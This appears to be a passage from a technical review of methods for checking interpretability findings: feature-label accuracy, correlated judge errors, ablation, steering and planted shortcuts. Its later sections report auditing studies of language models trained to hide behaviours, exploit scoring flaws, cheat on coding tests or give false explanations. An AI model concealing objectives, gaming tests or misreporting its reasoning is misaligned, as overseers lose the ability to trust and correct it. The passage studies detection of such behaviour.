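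The explainers' shared phrases had more influence, which didn't always help. One expert read the phrase "missing" before looking at feature 10361's examples, searched them for that idea, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The expert later noticed wordings such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, and did the same with two other labels. The two experts who studied the examples first made no such reversals. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence that the order matters, but reading the examples first takes no extra work.

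To estimate accuracy, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category by hand. The researcher then read Claude's reasons and decided the final labels. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with these labels by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. DECODE's default score thresholds, with no expert involved, scored 0.36. A single expert's session scored little better, at 0.37 to 0.41.

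The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the labels the classifier derived from them scored 0.23 to 0.29, a large difference that the average doesn't show. Part of the gap comes from the test set, because active seeding deliberately picks difficult features. Combining all three experts' results raised the score to 0.62, but this overstates the method's performance. Every feature in the test set had a manual label from at least one expert, so the combined score hardly depends on the classifier, whereas the other 16,151 features have only automatic labels.

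The score thresholds recognised only 10% of the noisy features in the test set and accepted 58% as well-explained, while the experts recognised 67–87%. All three experts also found that noisy activation was the main failure, at 43–46% of the SAE. The exact share is doubtful because they disagreed most about which features were noisy and which were well-explained. But if it is roughly right, the team should work on the SAE first, because better prompts for the explainers would fix only a small part of the problem.

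### When agreement is evidence

DECODE uses agreement between explainers as a sign that a description is reliable. This works if the explainers make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

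With *k* models and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. On two further datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote.

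If DECODE's three explainers made errors with the same correlation, they would be worth about 1.7 independent explainers. Nobody has measured the real figure, and describing features is a different task from comparing sentences. Llama is also the scorer, so the scores aren't a fully independent check on the explainers.

Explainers can also make the same mistake because they were given the same evidence. Three explainers given only the top examples of the "buffer" and "Buffy" feature would probably all have described buffers, even if the models were very different. Agreement is stronger evidence when each explainer is given a different sample from the whole activation range, or when one is given the text that activates the feature and another the words it promotes. In DECODE, Llama's examples covered the whole range, and the other two descriptions came from Neuronpedia, which had given its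 explainers different inputs.

A team can estimate the shared bias directly by having its explainers describe features whose meaning the team already knows, then counting how often they give the same wrong answer. Disagreement between explainers is useful even without this test, because it shows which features a person should read first.

### How well people read features

People also misread features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SAE features from six image models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic picture made to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, or described it in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

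Clicks are easier to get right when a feature covers half the picture, so the researchers adjusted for this. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and *p*<sub>μ</sub> the share below the heatmap's average value. The score for a click is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

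If 70% of the pixels have below-average values and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 91% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5.

The *plausibility* of a description is its CLIP similarity to the parts of the images that activated the feature most, with a chance level of 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives click scores as percentages.

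| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The two supervised models learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained for general use on images alone or on images with text. People understood the features of all four less well than those of ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it ranked last on clicks and agreement. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether a description is right, and a second person's independent description is a better check.

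Features that were active in a small, well-defined area were easier to understand, and this property correlated with the three measures at 0.82 to 0.99. Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability doesn't depend on how capable a model is, but the evidence for that is weaker. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, and with only six models, even a real trade-off of that size wouldn't be statistically significant.

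Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have done no better than chance (50%), but they chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out the wrong image.

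People make errors in simple labelling too. Oikarinen and colleagues found that online raters misjudged whether an image contained a concept about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard. At that error rate, with one rater per image, raters would mark 87 of the lizard images and 1,287 images without a lizard.

A majority vote among raters can be unreliable when a concept is rare. Suppose 1% of images show a lizard and each rater is right 87% of the time. If two of three raters say "lizard", the majority rule labels the image a lizard, but the probability that it shows one is only about 6%. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13 ≈ 6.7, and the "no" cancels one "yes". Three yeses would raise the probability to 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues combine ratings this way, using a vision-language model's guess as the starting probability.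 This needed about a fifth as many ratings as simpler methods for the same accuracy. Together with their importance sampling, it cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

### When an explanation doesn't match the user's reasoning

A check may also fail when someone has to use its result. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers (specialists in ultrasound scanning) and one junior doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from images of its head. They did this for 65 images without help, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images.

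The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement was not statistically significant. Six did better with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit.

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance when they don't match users' own decision making. The journal article, however, found no significant change in trust and offers the mismatch only as a hypothesis. The participants' comments give it some support. One found the explanations "very confusing", partly because the model used an area of the skull that can't be analysed by eye. Another lost interest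 in the predictions and stopped looking at them.

Sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so this task was unfamiliar to them, and the model alone had an error of only 9.4 days. Some of the evidence that seemed strange to them may therefore have been good. Similarly, an expert who rejects every unfamiliar feature in a feature check will remove some shortcuts, but may also remove features that work better than the expert's own.

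### Two kinds of expert

Judging validity often takes knowledge that the model's developers don't have. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) studied models that identify which application, such as Skype or Netflix, produced a piece of encrypted network traffic. Their neural network was 93.6% accurate with the internet addresses hidden. When they also hid the port numbers and the counters that keep packets in order, accuracy fell to 50.2%.

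Some of that fall might come from the masking itself, since the network had never seen packets without these fields. But masking can't be the whole explanation, because a simple classifier that saw only the ports and one of the counters reached 93.3%. After retraining without any of these fields, the neural network still reached 91.1%, so it didn't need them to do well, though this doesn't show that the evidence it used instead is valid.

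Software can run all of these tests, but a network expert has to judge what a port number means. Cherepanov and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises Spotify by its destination port. A machine learning expert can establish that the model relies on the port, and a network expert can recognise that this reflects how the data was collected. The team might then mask the port and retrain.

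Experts can also confirm that a surprising result makes sense rather than being a sign of a fault. For example, the neural network hardly used most of the encrypted content, which is reasonable because properly encrypted data should be indistinguishable from random noise.

*Model-Aware Visual Analytics for Aligning Data Shift in Network Traffic Classification* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which software flagged traffic that differed from the training data, and practitioners used a dashboard to work out why and plan a response. The evaluation was qualitative, so it doesn't show how many problems they would have missed without the tool. The team's two studies with experts, from 2022 and 2026, both found that highlighted bytes mean little to people who don't know the protocol, and that explanations mainly help developers and network analysts talk to each other.

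### Checking a random sample

One of the DECODE experts suggested showing users a random sample of the automatic labels. This is a cheap way to find out how far to trust any automated step. Suppose a program has matched 2,000 of an SAE's 16,384 features to expected concepts, and a person checks 300 random matches and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting that to 5% gives

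$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

So we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the matches, or 20 of the 2,000, are wrong. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n* for a sample of *n* matches with no errors. With three errors in the sample, the limit would be about 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer overlooks half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. The sample also has to be random, which rules out the features that experts label during active seeding, because DECODE picks many of them for being difficult.

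The sample doesn't include any of the 14,384 features that the program didn't match. If 1% of those fit an expected concept, the check has missed 144 features, which can't be detected from the 300 correct matches. Checking 300 random unmatched features would help, but even if none of them fit, up to about 143 missed features could remain. Lowering that limit to 20 would require checking about 2,160 random unmatched features and finding none that fit. It is more efficient to sample heavily among the near misses, where overlooked matches are most likely, and lightly elsewhere, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

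Rare categories also need their own samples. A random sample of 300 features would include about one case of incoherent splitting, or none, going by the DECODE experts' counts.

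## Testing by intervention and on models with planted features

Even if every match between a feature and a concept is right, the model may not use the feature. Ablation, steering and edits to the input can test whether it does.

### Why a matched feature may be idle

A feature's activating examples show what turns it on, but not what effect it has afterwards. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two separately. They start from the 20 tokens that an SAE feature's direction promotes most. The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the *output score*, they turn the feature up while the model continues the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much the highest-ranked token on the list gains:

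$$S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here *p* is the token's probability, *r* is its rank among all tokens, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat the word "school". Another feature promoted forms of "hair" and had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

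The first feature would still be a good match for "primary" if judged by its activating examples. High input scores were most common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, but they may still affect the answer through later features without promoting any particular word.

### Switching a feature off

If switching off a feature changes the answer, and switching off other features of similar strength changes it less, the model probably relied on that feature for that input. The reverse doesn't follow, as an invented melanoma classifier shows. Its border unit, *r*, has an activation of 1 on ragged lesions. A backup unit, *k*, detects the same raggedness, *e*, from an earlier layer, but the border unit normally suppresses it:

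$$k = \max(0,\ e - r), \qquad \text{score} = 2r + 1.5k - 1$$

The logistic function turns the score into a probability of melanoma. For a ragged lesion, *e* is 1, and the results are:

| Switched off | *r* | *k* | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Border unit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Backup unit | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 27% |

Switching off the border unit alone lowers the melanoma score by only 11 percentage points, and the classifier's prediction is still "melanoma". Switching off the backup unit alone changes nothing. Only switching off both reveals the full effect of raggedness, which is 46 points. When several features match the same concept, it therefore helps to ablate them together as well as separately.

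Ablation can also exaggerate a feature's importance. Suppose a unit in another classifier has an activation of 4 on smooth lesions and 5 on ragged ones, and adds its activation directly to the score. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score of a ragged lesion by 5, although raggedness contributed only 1. The activation was also never zero in training, so later layers may respond erratically. Replacing the activation with its value on smooth lesions avoids both problems.

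A third risk is that the ablation damages the model in general. Testing the ablated model on unrelated inputs helps to rule this out. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models given extra training on one narrow topic. When they removed directions that this training had added to the activations, the models did worse on the training topic but better on unrelated text. General damage would have made them worse on both.

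### Turning a feature up

To steer with feature *i*, Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the strongest activation of any feature on the prompt:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s \cdot a_{\max}$$

If the feature's activation is 3, the strongest activation is 20 and *s* is 0.5, the new value is 3 + 0.5 × 20 = 13. If the output changes, the feature can cause that change at a strength of 13. If the feature never exceeds 5 on real text, it may never have that effect in normal use.

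Arad and colleagues also replace the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of them. Some of the change in the output may come from reconstruction error, so the fair comparison is with a run that uses the SAE but leaves the feature unchanged.

If steering fails, the researchers may have picked an input feature. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.293. After Arad and colleagues removed the features with output scores below 0.1, the average rose to 0.546. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075. The steering may also have been too weak. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the strength a feature needs depends partly on how close its direction is to those of other features. In deep layers, the strength needed exceeded the largest they were willing to try.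 A test that uses the same strength for every feature will therefore miss some that work.

### Editing the input

Some tests add a concept to the input or remove it, without changing the model's internals. Researchers did this when they cut out the copyright tag, generated the "ox" scenes, and pasted rulers onto skin images. Text is often easier than images to edit without making the result unnatural.

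*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that makes such edits. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it incorrectly stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. After the system renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

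That edit also made the names shorter, which might have been the cause. But "upper" and "lower" triggered the mistake too, and "multiplier" and "offset" didn't, so the meaning of the names is a much better explanation than their length. The system runs 5 to 15 experiments like this for each behaviour, at a cost of about $1–2. Some behaviours are too unstable to explain this way. For example, the heroine of a story may change from Sarah to Anna after almost any rewording.

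Editing an input can show that a model's output depends on a concept, but not which feature represents that concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) combines edits with steering. The researchers added stop signs, red lights or pedestrians to a driving model's input and recorded which SAE features changed. They then turned up the most responsive features one at a time and measured the effect on braking. Features that had risen more after an edit also tended to cause more braking. Together, the two tests give better evidence than either alone, because they link the object to the feature and the feature to the car's behaviour.

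### Searching for inputs that break a rule

A person has to think of each edit, or at least decide what kind to try. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose an automatic search for inputs that break an expected rule, such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They add linear probes for "red" and "octagonal" to the network's hidden layers, then use fuzzy logic to turn the rule into a number between 0 and 1. In one standard version, "and" means multiplying and "not" means subtracting from 1, which gives

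$$\text{truth} = 1 - p_{\text{red}}\;p_{\text{octagonal}}\,(1 - p_{\text{stop sign}})$$

An algorithm can follow the gradient of this formula to find the smallest change to a picture that makes the rule false.

Suppose the network gives a photograph 0.9 for "red", 0.9 for "octagonal" and 0.95 for "stop sign". The rule's truth value is then 0.96. If a small change to the photograph lowers "stop sign" to 0.2 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, the truth value falls to 0.35, and the search has found a violation. An ordinary attack, which only tries to change the answer, might also lower "red" to 0.1. The truth value would then be 0.93, because the network no longer detects a red sign, so the low "stop sign" score is consistent with the rule.

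A rule can also give a necessary condition, such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". The search might break this rule by finding a picture that the network still labels "stop sign" although its probe no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary attack would not report this picture, because the network's answer hasn't changed.

A violation may come from an error in the probe rather than in the network. The changes may also be too small for a person to see, so a violation doesn't show that the rule fails on ordinary photographs. Dankworth and Schwalbe's paper sets out the theory and a plan for experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet, so we don't yet know how useful the violations are.

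### Planting a shortcut and asking people to find it

Researchers can test the tools themselves by planting a feature and seeing whether users find it. ICON's designers did this with the lens artifact in skin images, but they gave ICON a list of concepts that included the lens. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the case where the user doesn't know what to look for.

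In one study, researchers planted a shortcut in the training images for one class, such as a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. The models were trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each shortcut.

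On hand X-rays with the tag, saliency maps from the models that used the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with a map highlighting only the tag. But maps from normal models had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so a tag highlighted in a saliency map was weak evidence that the model used it. If users looked only at X-rays without the tag, the maps couldn't show that the model used it.

In the user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Adebayo and colleagues warned half of the groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

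| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, people with any explanation were more hesitant about it than people with none, but their median rating of 3 was not a rejection. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts.

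Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier. Four were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley that made the classifier output "bullfrog". Another four were visual styles, such as a jellybean texture. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the classifier output "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles worked 82–100% of the time, and the ordinary objects 31–43%.

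Most of the 16 saliency methods that Casper and colleagues tested hardly beat an edge detector at highlighting the pasted triggers, even on images that contained them. They then tried nine methods that don't require the user to have an example of the trigger. These methods generate or search for images that make the model give the wrong answer. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50% on average. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean that about 43% had recognised it. None of the methods worked when the trigger was a style.

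Nicolson's thesis describes another way to look for such triggers. The method learns a mapping from CLIP's text embeddings to the classifier's activations and uses it to convert phrases into concept activation vectors. A user can then rank a long list of phrases by their effect on a class without collecting photographs for each one.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, teams investigate a model without knowing what its developers have planted. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a language model it had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists SAE features among the techniques that led teams to it. The teams also used other techniques, so the result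 doesn't show how much the features contributed.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. Its targets are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into some versions with example conversations and into others with documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to disclose its behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the behaviour was right.

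| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Having it write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Starting many of its answers for it | 51.6% |
| Steering it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used varied prompts written by another language model. Tools that read activations did worse, and SAEs gave little benefit overall. Steering models towards honesty was counterproductive because they often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating. Someone could mistake a steering side effect like this for a discovery.

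SAEs did help the agent identify some behaviours, such as scepticism about AI regulation. In models trained on documents and discouraged from confessing by the weaker of the two methods, the agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, 8 of 16 with SAE features, and 15 of 16 with the tool that starts the model's answers. A tool can also find relevant evidence without helping the investigator. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

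*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a better result on AuditBench than any of these tools, using extra training that makes a model report its own learned behaviours.

A planted behaviour may also be weaker than its label suggests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model, as the screening required. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other 6, the cause may be the weak behaviour rather than the tool.

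### When questioning is enough

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled what models would say about their decisions, because an investigator doesn't need to look inside a model that explains itself truthfully. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule. An invented example is "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70". Some copies learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain. An agent saw ten decisions by each copy and had to predict others. The table gives the agent's accuracy.

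| Extra evidence | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. It helped in every column of the results, though the model's own explanation helped more when it was true. SAE features never helped. To see why, Zhong and colleagues added up the activations of all features whose descriptions mentioned a given piece of information, and tested whether the total predicted whether the rule used it. The AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, compared with over 0.79 for the gradient methods.

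Every input contained all ten pieces of information, so features for the unused pieces were active too. A check that only matched descriptions would have reported ten matches for a rule that used at most four pieces. The SAEs also came from Gemma Scope and had not been trained on the altered copies, so they may have lacked features for the new rules.

### Are planted features easier to find?

Many planted features are unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues compared the activations of 33 specially trained models with those of the originals on only the first five tokens of unrelated web texts. The average difference often revealed the training topic. In a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary", and steering with it produced recipes. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general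 purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easy a planted habit is to find. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method, then looked for the habits with four tools. The results varied widely with the method. The most realistic method, which worked the habit into the model's normal training, often made it harder to find. Training a new model on the altered model's answers made it much harder still.

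Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs, natural language autoencoders and *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about activations) on natural behaviours. An agent had to predict whether a proposed edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games.

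Their explanation is that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as cats in the activations for a question about physics. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, as with the names "max" and "min". The tools could show that the model represented those names and made the mistake, but rarely linked the names to the mistake. The natural language autoencoder's text explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

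Planted features can be harder to find than ordinary shortcuts, because a model may be trained not to admit to a planted feature, while ordinary shortcuts involve no such training. But success on a narrowly trained model is weak evidence that a tool will work on an ordinary one. Failure on a narrowly trained model is more worrying, provided the model actually learned the planted feature.

### Finding something nobody has named

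A tool that confirms a known shortcut may be of little use for finding an unknown one. A person who knows about a hospital tag can test that one idea, and if the test has a 5% false alarm rate, that is the chance of wrongly blaming the tag. Someone who runs the same test on all 16,384 features of an SAE should expect about 819 false alarms, and then has to decide which of the other flagged features is a shortcut.

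Studies with planted features also differ in how much information they give the person or agent looking for the feature. Casper and colleagues gave participants eight options that included the right answer. AuditBench's agent had no list of options, but it knew that there was a behaviour to find and could make ten guesses. In a real audit, there may be nothing to find. Adebayo and colleagues included normal models to account for this, so a tool that made people suspicious of every model would not have looked successful.

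The test itself must not reveal the answer either. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the investigator, GPT-6 Astra, could only send invented patients to a medical model and read its predictions. The researchers planted flaws in the software between the two. Before starting, they checked all 32 models to make sure flawed ones returned answers and error messages in the same form as clean ones. Otherwise, the investigator might have detected that a flaw had been planted without finding the flaw itself.
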